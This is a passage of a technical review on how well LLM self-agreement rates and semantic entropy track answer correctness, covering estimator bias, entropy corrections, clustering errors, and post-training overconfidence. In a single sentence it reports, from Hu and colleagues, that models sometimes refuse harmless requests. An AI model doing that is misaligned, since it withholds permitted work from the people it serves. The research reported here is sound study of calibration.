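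If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% and ten samples are used to select one, the less common answer is selected about 27% of the time when ties are broken at random. The same-sample estimate averages 64.7% and the held-out estimate averages 54.7%, so they miss c*, which is 60%, by similar amounts in opposite directions. Someone shown the selected answer may care more about its probability than about c*, and the held-out estimate of that probability is unbiased.

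How large the biases are depends mainly on the margin Δ, the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers. Wang and colleagues scale it by the sample size:

standardized margin = Δ √(n / p)

where p is the combined probability of the top two. It is 0.63 in the 60/40 example. They prove that the bias of either estimate is at most the smaller of these two quantities:

C √(ln(2K) / 2n)  and  (K − 1) exp(−nΔ² / 2p)

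K is the number of semantic classes and C is a constant. The first quantity applies at any margin, but halving it takes four times as many samples. The second falls exponentially with the number of samples, so it soon becomes tiny when one answer is clearly more common than the others.

Wang and colleagues then extend the result from single questions to expected calibration error (ECE). The measured ECE can differ from the true ECE, which is computed with c* itself, for three reasons: the samples may select the wrong answer, the confidence in the selected answer may be off, or a small error may move a score into another bin. The first two errors shrink to zero as both sets of samples grow, and so does the third unless many questions have a c* right at a bin edge. Barring that case, both versions of the measured ECE converge to the true ECE.

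These guarantees are of little use with ten samples. For a question with seven possible answers, the top two having probabilities of 70% and 20%, the second bound is about 0.006 with 50 samples. With ten it is 1.5, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

### When a lower ECE is further from the truth

If a model's agreement exceeds its accuracy, lowering the confidence reduces the ECE. Wang and colleagues prove that for such a model the held-out version has the lower ECE on questions with small margins. They add that this lower ECE is not necessarily more accurate, because it can fall below the true value.

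In the 60/40 example, suppose a model is right on 40% of many such questions, so its true agreement exceeds its accuracy by 0.20. On average, the same-sample estimate gives a gap of 0.25 and the held-out estimate gives 0.15. The held-out result looks better because its gap is smaller, but it is off by 0.053, while the same-sample result is off by 0.047.

According to the theory, the held-out ECE is closer to the truth only when the standardized margin is below about 0.61. Above that, until the two estimates practically coincide, the held-out ECE is lower but less accurate. This limit corresponds to a margin between the top two answers of about 9 percentage points with 50 samples and about 19 with ten. The argument also requires the model to be overconfident. If a model is right more often than it agrees with itself, a downward bias in estimated agreement would raise the ECE.

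### The test on five commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested both estimates on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and PopQA (questions about lesser-known people and things). Each model answered each question 50 times. The same-sample estimate used all 50 answers. For the held-out estimate, they split the answers into two sets of 25 and averaged over ten random splits. They also used a third source of confidence, the percentage the model stated, averaged over its answers.

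The held-out estimate had the lowest ECE of the three sources in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and its ECE was never higher than the same-sample estimate's. It still ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. The table lists the held-out estimate's ECE for each combination, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 (34%) | 0.45 (10%) | 0.26 (40%) |
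| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 (48%) | 0.44 (21%) | 0.39 (51%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.17 (61%) | 0.52 (15%) | 0.31 (51%) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 (23%) | 0.58 (7%) | 0.30 (41%) |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 (26%) | 0.67 (5%) | 0.47 (39%) |

The number of usable questions differed between models (499 on PopQA for Claude but about 2,000 for the others), so small differences between rows mean little.

The bias behaved much as the theory predicts. As the number of samples n grew from 10 to 50, the same-sample ECE fell and the held-out ECE rose, toward a common value. On questions with small margins, the two differed by around 0.05, and this gap shrank slightly faster than the predicted rate of 1/√n.

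Over all questions the difference was much smaller. With the five models pooled, holding out samples lowered the ECE by 2% to 4%, from 0.323 to 0.311 on SimpleQA, from 0.556 to 0.542 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 0.340 to 0.334 on PopQA. Almost all of the miscalibration came from models whose repeated answers agreed far more often than they were right. Claude's average agreement on SimpleQA, for example, was 0.84, while its accuracy was 0.48. With ten samples, the bias on a question evenly split between two answers would be about 0.12 instead of 0.06, but even that is far below an ECE of 0.67.

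Stated confidence was better calibrated in the other three cases (Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral on PopQA). On SimpleQA, Claude's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.20, against 0.35 for the held-out estimate. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to stated confidence. When the software could not read a percentage from an answer, Wang and colleagues recorded the confidence as 100%, which makes an overconfident model look worse.

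GPT-5.4 grouped all five models' answers by meaning, including its own. Wang and colleagues do not say who or what graded the answers against the reference answers, so it is unclear how many of the correctness labels behind these figures are wrong.

### Entropy from few samples is too low

Small samples bias semantic entropy downward, which again makes the model look more certain than it is. For two equally likely answers, the true entropy is 0.69 nats, but ten samples give 0.64 on average. The shortfall grows with the number of possible answers, because a small sample misses rare ones. If a model has five answers, and the second is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely as the first, and so on, the fifth appears on average less than once in ten samples.

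McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the effect on five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They compared the usual entropy estimate from ten samples with the entropy from 100, which they treated as the true value. The mean squared error ranged from 0.09 for Gemma 3 on HotpotQA, whose questions come with background text, to 2.04 (a typical error of about 1.4) for Mistral 7B on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. Estimates that used the probabilities the model assigns to its sentences, as the original semantic entropy does, were too low on average by about as much as the usual estimate.

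Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. Their solution, due to Good and Turing, is to look at the species seen exactly once. If these make up a tenth of all sightings, then about a tenth of the animals probably belong to species that nobody has seen yet. A corrected entropy uses this estimate:

H = −Σ C p ln(C p) / [1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ]

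where p is a class's share of the samples and C is one minus the estimated unseen share. The denominator gives extra weight to rare classes, since a sample this small could easily have missed them. In the bridge example, with classes of 7, 2 and 1, the unseen share is 1/10 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

McCabe and colleagues combined this count with a second estimate of the number of classes, based on how strongly the answers entail each other. Their version had a lower error than the usual one for all five models on all four datasets. For Mistral 7B on BioASQ, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

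The Good–Turing correction does not change the entropy estimate for unanimous samples. If all ten answers agree, no class appears exactly once, so the estimated unseen share is zero and the entropy estimate stays at zero.

A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't always detect errors better, either. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces another correction, SHADE, and compares estimates of the number of classes with the number found in 100 samples. A plain count was off by an average of 4.2 classes with five samples, 3.7 with ten and 1.5 with fifty. SHADE reduced these errors to 2.9, 3.0 and 1.1. It also detected wrong answers better than uncorrected entropy with five samples (average AUROC 0.69 against 0.67), but worse with ten (0.69 against 0.70). These gaps are small, and the results table lists discrete semantic entropy separately, with lower scores, even though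 the paper defines it the same way as uncorrected entropy.

### Bayesian estimates and adaptive sampling

A Bayesian estimate can distinguish five matching answers from ten. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start with a Dirichlet prior over how the model's probability is spread across meanings, and update it with each sample. The score is the average entropy of the possible distributions, weighted by how plausible each one is given the samples.

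Suppose a question has two possible answers and every split between them is equally plausible at first. The expected entropy is 0.35 nats after five matching samples and 0.25 nats after ten, while the usual formula gives zero in both cases.

In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown. Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training questions to estimate how common each number of meanings is, then average over the possibilities that the samples leave open. They also use the probabilities the model assigned to its sentences. If the model gave "It's Paris" a probability of 0.4, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.4, so the method discards every distribution that gives it less. This makes even a single sample informative, but it requires probabilities that are unavailable for many commercial models.

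The variance of this belief indicates how uncertain the entropy estimate is. The detector keeps sampling until the variance falls below a chosen limit, so it draws more samples for difficult questions than for clear ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the method with three open models on four datasets. With two samples per question, its AUROC was on average 0.07 higher than that of entropy computed from class counts. The advantage fell to 0.02 with five samples. With the adaptive budget, the method needed 59% as many samples as standard semantic entropy to detect hallucinations equally well. (The figure is 53% in the abstract of the journal version.) In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) later combined adaptive Bayesian estimation with a targeted search for different meanings. They report needing about half as many samples as existing methods when the budget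 is small.

Both studies report how well the scores rank answers, which leaves open whether the scores are better calibrated.

### Wrongly split and merged classes

The calculations so far assume that the detector groups answers correctly. Splitting one meaning into two classes makes agreement look too low, and merging two meanings into one class makes it look too high. In the bridge example, merging 1931 with 1934 raises the agreement rate from 0.70 to 0.90 and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.33.

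McCabe and colleagues compared automatic grouping by meaning with a person's grouping, using GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions that each had several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". When the person found more than one meaning among the answers to a question, a small entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of answer pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 84%. When the person found only one meaning, the small model agreed on 89% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 80%, and every disagreement was a pair that the model had wrongly split.

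If one of ten equivalent answers ends up in a class of its own, 20% of the pairs are classified wrongly. This one mistake lowers the agreement rate from 1.0 to 0.9 and raises the entropy from zero to 0.33.

Grouping answers by the numerical similarity of their texts was sensitive to its settings. McCabe and colleagues tested one such method, which joins answers within a chosen distance of each other. When they tripled that distance, which makes the method merge answers more readily, its agreement with the person on ambiguous questions fell from 82% of pairs to 66%.

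Small changes in the input can also cause equivalent answers to be put in separate groups. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a test in which a detector added the question to each answer before comparing meanings, to clarify short answers. The general-purpose entailment model had not been trained on text in that format and failed to recognise nearly identical answers as equivalent, which raised the entropy. Entailment models also tend to rely too much on wording, which *SINdex* (2025) gives as a reason to group answers by other means.

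Wrongly splitting equivalent answers raises the entropy estimate, while small samples lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel. McCabe and colleagues point out that a detector built on an estimate that is too low does not necessarily give scores that are too low. Fixing only one of the errors can therefore make a score less accurate.

### Long answers and pairwise similarity

The more an answer contains, the less likely another answer is to entail all of it. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* gives an example with the capital of Australia. Almost all the samples agreed on the capital, but several that correctly named Canberra added invented history or statistics. Each sample went into its own class, so the entropy was near its maximum. The remedy was to extract the short answer first and group the samples by that alone. The high entropy wrongly suggested uncertainty about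 the capital, but the added details were hallucinations, and a detector that looks only at the extracted answer will miss them.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of classes when Llama 3.1 8B answered SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The model's answers were still short, averaging 4.1 words across five datasets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B. Once each of ten samples has its own class, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, whether the answers are nearly the same or completely different.

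Their alternative skips the grouping and compares the answers in pairs:

score = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ)

Here f is the similarity of two answers, measured by word overlap, and τ is a scale factor, normally 1. The less an answer resembles the others, the higher it makes the score. Semantic entropy is a special case in which similarity depends only on whether two answers share a class.

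Average AUROC over the five question-answering datasets rose from 0.79 with discrete semantic entropy to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini. The gain was larger for summaries, which are longer. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated these with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. The ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.64 under one measure of summary quality and from 0.14 to 0.26 under another. McCabe and colleagues found a smaller advantage in their own tests on short answers, where the pairwise score ranked sixth of eleven methods, above standard semantic entropy but below their corrected version of it.

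The pairwise score is harder to interpret as a probability than the scores it replaces. With ten answers and τ at 1, it ranges from −3.30 when all the answers are identical to −2.46 when no two share a word. An agreement rate at least estimates the probability that the model will repeat its answer, but a score of −2.9 doesn't correspond to any probability until someone compares it with labelled answers.

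## Experiments on whether unadjusted agreement rates match accuracy

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and five colleagues at Apple tested dozens of open models and found that a base model's agreement rate, which measures how often it repeats an answer, often matches how often that answer is right. There is no obvious reason for the two to match, but the researchers explain it as a by-product of the way developers train base models. The match mostly broke down in models with further training, and in base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

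### Calibration over classes of answers

Nakkiran and colleagues use B to denote the function that assigns each answer to a class. The theory allows any B, and a model can be calibrated for one B but not for another. In the experiments, B grouped answers by meaning. The language model Qwen3-14B shortened each full-sentence answer to its core and judged which trivia answers meant the same thing. For maths questions, software compared the final numbers or expressions.

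As in Sem-ECE, confidence is the model's true probability of giving an answer in its most common class. The agreement rate estimates this probability. The model is calibrated over the classes of B if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

### The link between calibration and training loss

Developers train a base model by minimising log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the text that actually came next. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Its loss could be lowered by multiplying the probability of every answer in the most common class by 0.64 on each of these questions, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This reduces the confidence from 70% to 60% and raises the combined probability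 of the other answers from 30% to 40%.

Lowering the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the log loss by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the most common answer is right. It lowers the loss by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288, on the other 40%. The average loss falls by 0.023. If the most common answer had been right on 70% of the questions, the same change would have raised the average loss by 0.022.

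The central theorem generalises this example to every reweighting that multiplies the probability of the most common class by a factor depending only on the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated over the classes of B exactly when no such reweighting lowers its loss. This is because a very small reweighting at a given confidence changes the loss in proportion to the confidence minus the accuracy. If the two are equal at every level of confidence, no small reweighting lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, no large one does either.

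Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version. For instance, if no reweighting can lower the loss by more than 0.02, the calibration error is at most 0.10.

### Which steps are proved and which are conjectured

The theorem holds for any model, any B and any set of questions, but it doesn't show that real training removes all useful reweightings. Showing that requires two further steps, both of which are conjectures with partial support.

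The first conjecture is that a base model finishes training with no easily learned improvement left. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and others supports this for an idealised form of training that finds the best network of a given size. Nakkiran and colleagues also observe that developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy even as the loss on unseen images rises. This could explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

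The second conjecture is that a reweighting is easy to learn if the model can forecast which class its own answer will fall into. To answer "Paris" less often when asked for the capital of France, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token on. The required change is simple:

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (f − 1) g]

Here f is the factor for the most common class, and g is the probability that the answer will be in that class if the model writes this token next. A token that makes "Paris" certain gets the full factor f, and a token that rules it out gets a factor of 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute this adjustment once g is available, but not that training finds such a circuit.

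If both conjectures are right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. The conjectures give no reason to expect calibration after training with other objectives, or when the model has to work through a long calculation before it can predict its answer.

The argument covers only the most common answer. Calibrating the probability of every class at once would require far more reweightings than a model could learn. In the bridge example, this theory gives some reason to trust a base model's 0.70 for 1931, but none to trust its 0.20 for 1934. The questions also have to resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

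### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets test factual knowledge (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two test maths (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level). They used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1. Each prompt began with five solved examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, reasoning followed by an answer.

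Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. On competition maths, the SmoothECE of the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters was between 0.017 and 0.031. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model and its post-trained version:

| Answer style | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 |
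| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.203 | 0.126 |

A model can be well calibrated even if it is bad at maths. A model that gets 20% of the questions right is calibrated if its answers are scattered enough that the agreement rate is also about 20%. Results were similar for phrases and full sentences, which supports the idea that calibration depends on the meaning of the answer. The solved examples varied their sentence structure so that the model would phrase the same answer in many ways.

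The 0.947 figure should be treated with caution, because an overconfident model can reach it only if nearly all its samples agree and almost none of the resulting answers match the reference. That may partly be due to how the model formatted its replies or how the software read them. Nakkiran and colleagues also discarded maths replies that were too long to be a word or phrase, because some models, especially from the Qwen family, reasoned despite the instruction. The remaining replies may therefore not be typical.

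### Preference training and overconfidence

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they agreed with themselves more often than they were right. To find out which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models of one lineage. The first was the base model, Mistral-7B. The second, a version of Zephyr, had been trained to imitate example answers to instructions. The third had received the same training, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of answers that a judge preferred relative to those the judge rejected.

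The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same log loss as base-model training, while DPO's loss does not reward true probabilities. But the comparison covers a single lineage of small, older models, so it can't show how much each kind of training harms calibration in general.

The first version of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributed poorer calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", which uses reinforcement learning. The abstract of the conference version attributes it to instruction-tuning procedures in general. The broader wording fits the Mistral comparison poorly, because training a model to imitate answers to instructions is also instruction tuning and harmed calibration less than reinforcement learning did.

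Studies of other confidence scores show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence scores. The post-trained versions were more accurate but worse calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers. The model's average confidence increased, and one measure of its calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Neither result is about agreement rates. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the general pattern to incentives, because developers optimise what they measure and rarely measure calibration.

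Researchers have tried to correct poor calibration by, for example, adjusting the temperature (Lamb and colleagues) or rewarding consistency together with correctness during training (*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, 2026).

### Reasoning and weak majorities

Reasoning made base models underconfident on maths. On competition problems, the calibration error of the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters rose to between 0.20 and 0.23.

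Underconfidence arises when the most common answer is nearly always right but appears in only a modest share of the samples. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem correctly in 60% of its attempts, and its slips lead to many different wrong numbers. Of 50 samples, about 30 give the right answer, and no wrong answer appears more than a few times. The most common answer is then right on nearly every such problem, but the agreement rate is only about 0.60. This rate is a good estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds, but it greatly understates how often the most common answer is right.

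Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school maths and overconfident on competition maths, but reasoning did not always worsen their calibration. In the table above, the post-trained Qwen3 model had a much lower calibration error with reasoning than without it, and the versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters show the same pattern. The finding that reasoning worsens calibration therefore applies most clearly to base models, which were well calibrated without it.

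*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar improvement in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning lowered the ECE of agreement rates in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison, but calibration sometimes remained poor. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the ECE fell from 0.521 to 0.268 on visual maths problems and from 0.752 to 0.542 on a harder set of mixed questions.

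Reasoning can also make wrong answers match more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, eight times each, at temperature 0.6. Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. For example, if three of five wrong answers are identical and the other two match nothing else, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.3.

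This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On the MATH-500 problems it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and on the expert-level science questions of GPQA from 0.65 to 0.77. Among questions that produced errors both with and without reasoning, it also rose in all nine combinations that had enough such questions, so the increase was not just a result of the models failing on different questions in the two conditions.

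On its own, this effect would make agreement rates more overconfident. But the models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi did not measure calibration, so it is unclear which effect was larger. The result does show that reasoning does not always produce the scattered mistakes that make base models underconfident. In post-trained models, the remaining mistakes may be the ones the model makes repeatedly.

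### Model size

Model size made little difference to the calibration of base models that answered directly, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Developers rarely disclose how much computation and data they used, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Earlier studies had found that larger base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but those studies used the probabilities of single tokens.

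Accuracy limits how large an overconfident model's calibration error can be. A model that is right on 90% of the questions can't be overconfident by more than 10 percentage points on average, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and calibration. A more capable model may therefore have a lower ECE only because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its agreement rate is no more informative.

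### Predicting calibration from self-forecasts

If the theory is right, a base model should be calibrated when it can predict its own answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on grade-school maths with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and kept only each answer's final result. Then they added a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to the model and trained the adapter to produce those results immediately. If the model normally reasons before answering, the adapter must learn to predict the result of that reasoning without carrying it out.

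The measure of success is

forecast gap = log loss of the adapter − semantic entropy of the model

on 2,000 questions that the adapter had not seen. The semantic entropy is the lowest loss that any forecaster could reach, since the model's answers vary at random. A gap of zero means that the adapter reproduces the distribution of answers exactly. The forecast does not have to be correct about the maths, so the test needs no reference answers.

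Testing five models with three answer styles gave 15 data points. Those with a small gap also had a small calibration error, as the theory predicts. The points with a large gap were the reasoning ones and the one for the smallest model answering in full sentences. Much of the correlation therefore reflects the difference between reasoning and direct answers, which the main experiment had already shown. A stronger test would check whether the gap predicts differences in calibration error among models that answer in the same way.

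A model's answers can also be easy to forecast even when its agreement rate is poorly calibrated. For example, a post-trained model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample is very easy to forecast, but its agreement rate of 1.0 is useless as an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The theory applies only to models trained with log loss, so a good self-forecast is little evidence that most models in use are calibrated.

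### Limits of the design

All four question sets have short answers that software can compare with a reference, so the results don't show whether agreement rates are calibrated for long answers such as a biography or a medical summary.

The sampling temperature also affects calibration. Training adjusts a model's probabilities at temperature 1, but many applications use a lower temperature. For single-token answers, halving the temperature squares the probabilities before they are rescaled, so a split of 70% to 30% becomes about 84% to 16%. The most common answer and its accuracy stay the same, but the agreement rate rises by about 14 points.

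The most important limit is that the good results are for base models, while people mostly use post-trained models. In the Sem-ECE tests of five commercial models, the held-out ECE was never below 0.17.

### Later tests on GPQA

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The samples came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts. The table shows the results on GPQA, whose questions have four options.

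| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | ECE | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

The largest model's repeated answers agreed most often, and it had the highest expected calibration error (ECE). Asking the mini model to reason raised its accuracy but barely changed its agreement rate, so the two were closer. The participants had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini with known versions on 48 questions. Each model answered 48% correctly. GPT-4.1 again had the higher ECE, at 0.41 against 0.34, though with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

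Some of the agreement was due to the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. This effect can't be seen in an agreement rate if every prompt lists the options in the same order.

A smaller check on Anthropic's models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94 but was right on 58% of the questions, with an ECE of 0.35. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right slightly more often and had an ECE of 0.24. These models reason internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer, so reasoning did not remove the overconfidence.

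Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reached the opposite conclusion. Of the four confidence scores they compared, only the agreement rate was well calibrated, on GPQA as well as on easier question sets. They tested twelve post-trained models, including several trained to reason, on seven sets of science and maths questions, and computed agreement rates from ten long answers per prompt.

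In Ding's study, models chose one of four options for each GPQA question. Müller and colleagues instead showed the model each option separately and asked whether it was correct, so every question produced four yes-or-no judgements. A model that rejected every option in every sample would be right on 75% of these judgements without identifying any correct answers.

Müller and colleagues also scored every sample, not only the majority answer. With yes-or-no judgements, this guarantees that part of the reliability diagram will show perfect calibration. If ten samples split five to five, exactly five are right, regardless of the model. Good calibration in this setup therefore does not imply that a majority answer with 80% agreement is right 80% of the time.

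One of their summary measures, the correlation between agreement and accuracy across the bins of the reliability diagram, is also weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. It would be perfect even if accuracy rose only from 40% to 60% as agreement rose from 0 to 1.

These objections do not apply to the three sets of arithmetic questions, where the models had to produce a number and Müller and colleagues again found good calibration. The benchmark is therefore evidence that post-training and reasoning do not always ruin the calibration of agreement rates. Müller and colleagues expect calibration to fail when the model repeats the same mistake, the question is ambiguous, or the software groups the answers wrongly.

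### Questions with many good answers

Post-training may raise agreement on all kinds of questions, including those that should get varied answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that four familiar failures are forms of miscalibration. The first is confidence that does not reflect correctness, as in hallucinations. The second is too narrow a range of answers, such as stories that all follow the same clichés. The other two are failing to follow a requested probability distribution and misjudging one's own competence, for instance by refusing harmless requests. In each case, they compare the distribution the model produces with the one it should match.

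Hu and colleagues cite evidence that each stage of post-training makes a model's output less varied. This fits the overconfidence in the experiments above, since a model that varies its answers less will also repeat more of its wrong ones. They present their framework as a way to diagnose failures and do not claim that miscalibration is the root cause of every failure. Their position paper adds no new test of agreement rates.

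Their examples do show where an agreement rate stops being a sensible measure of confidence. GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, so a detector would give that answer an agreement rate above 0.6. A model that followed the instruction would give each number 10% of the time, but the detector would treat its answers as probable hallucinations.

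## Recalibration experiments with labelled answers

If a model's repeated answers agree more often than they are right, researchers can use labelled answers to measure the gap and correct for it. One method changes the token probabilities from which the model samples, so that its answers agree less often. Another leaves the samples unchanged and converts the detector's score into a probability. Some researchers retrain the model itself so that agreement becomes a better sign of correctness.

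### Tuning the temperature before sampling

Temperature scaling raises every token probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%.

Lamb and colleagues tested whether one well-chosen temperature calibrates a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. They used three post-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B) and three question sets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test what a model remembers, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. For each model and question set, they fitted the temperature on about 60,000 questions, chose among several training settings on 2,000 more, and tested the fitted temperature on another 2,000, with ten samples per question.

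The fitting lowers the log loss on the tokens of the reference answer, or a variant of that loss that also spreads out the probabilities wherever the model's top token is wrong. It doesn't compare agreement with accuracy, so it isn't guaranteed to calibrate the agreement rate.

Lamb and colleagues compared seven ways to turn samples into confidence in a meaning. Most use an answer's length-adjusted probability, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The table shows the results of all seven for the bridge example (classes of 7, 2 and 1), assuming that every answer has a length-adjusted probability of 0.8. Each method's values for the three classes are rescaled to add up to 1.

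| Measure | Value for a class before rescaling | Confidence in "1931" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of samples | 0.70 |
| Likelihood | Sum of the answers' probabilities | 0.70 |
| Mean likelihood | Average of the answers' probabilities | 0.33 |
| Internal consistency | Sum of the probabilities, reduced according to their entropy within the class | 0.33 |
| Bayesian | Share of samples times the product of the probabilities | 0.41 |
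| Tempered Bayesian | The Bayesian value raised to a power, here 2 | 0.49 |
| Gibbs | Share of samples times the product raised to a power, here 0.5 | 0.56 |

The last three measures multiply numbers below 1, so they penalise large classes, which helps when a model is overconfident. The internal consistency measure is meant to penalise classes whose answers differ in probability, but its formula does the reverse because entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal.

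The next table gives the calibration error of the agreement rate. Lamb and colleagues measured it with a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. Besides the tuned temperature and two fixed ones, they tested two corrections that are more flexible. Adaptive scaling uses a small neural network to choose a temperature for each token position. Their version of Platt scaling gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset.

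| Model and questions | Fixed, labelled 1.0 | Fixed, labelled 0.5 | Tuned | Adaptive | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.204 | 0.170 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.315 | 0.314 |
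| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.152 | 0.109 |
| Ministral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| Ministral, SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.090 |

In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the tuned temperature had the lowest calibration error in five of six cases on the two question sets that test memory. On SQuAD, tuning made the agreement rate less well calibrated for all three models, so the paper's conclusion that tuning consistently improves calibration is too broad. The models answer about 95% of SQuAD questions correctly, so a higher temperature probably makes their repeated answers disagree too often. The selection step could not prevent this because every candidate was a tuned model.

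Tuning improved discrimination on SQuAD. It raised the AUROC of Qwen's agreement rate to 0.73, from 0.53 and 0.62 at the fixed temperatures, perhaps because the samples were unanimous on fewer questions. The AUROC of Qwen's semantic entropy also rose, to 0.78 from 0.57 and 0.67. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as Ministral on Natural Questions, where the AUROC of the agreement rate was 0.73 with tuning and 0.75 at the temperature labelled 0.5.

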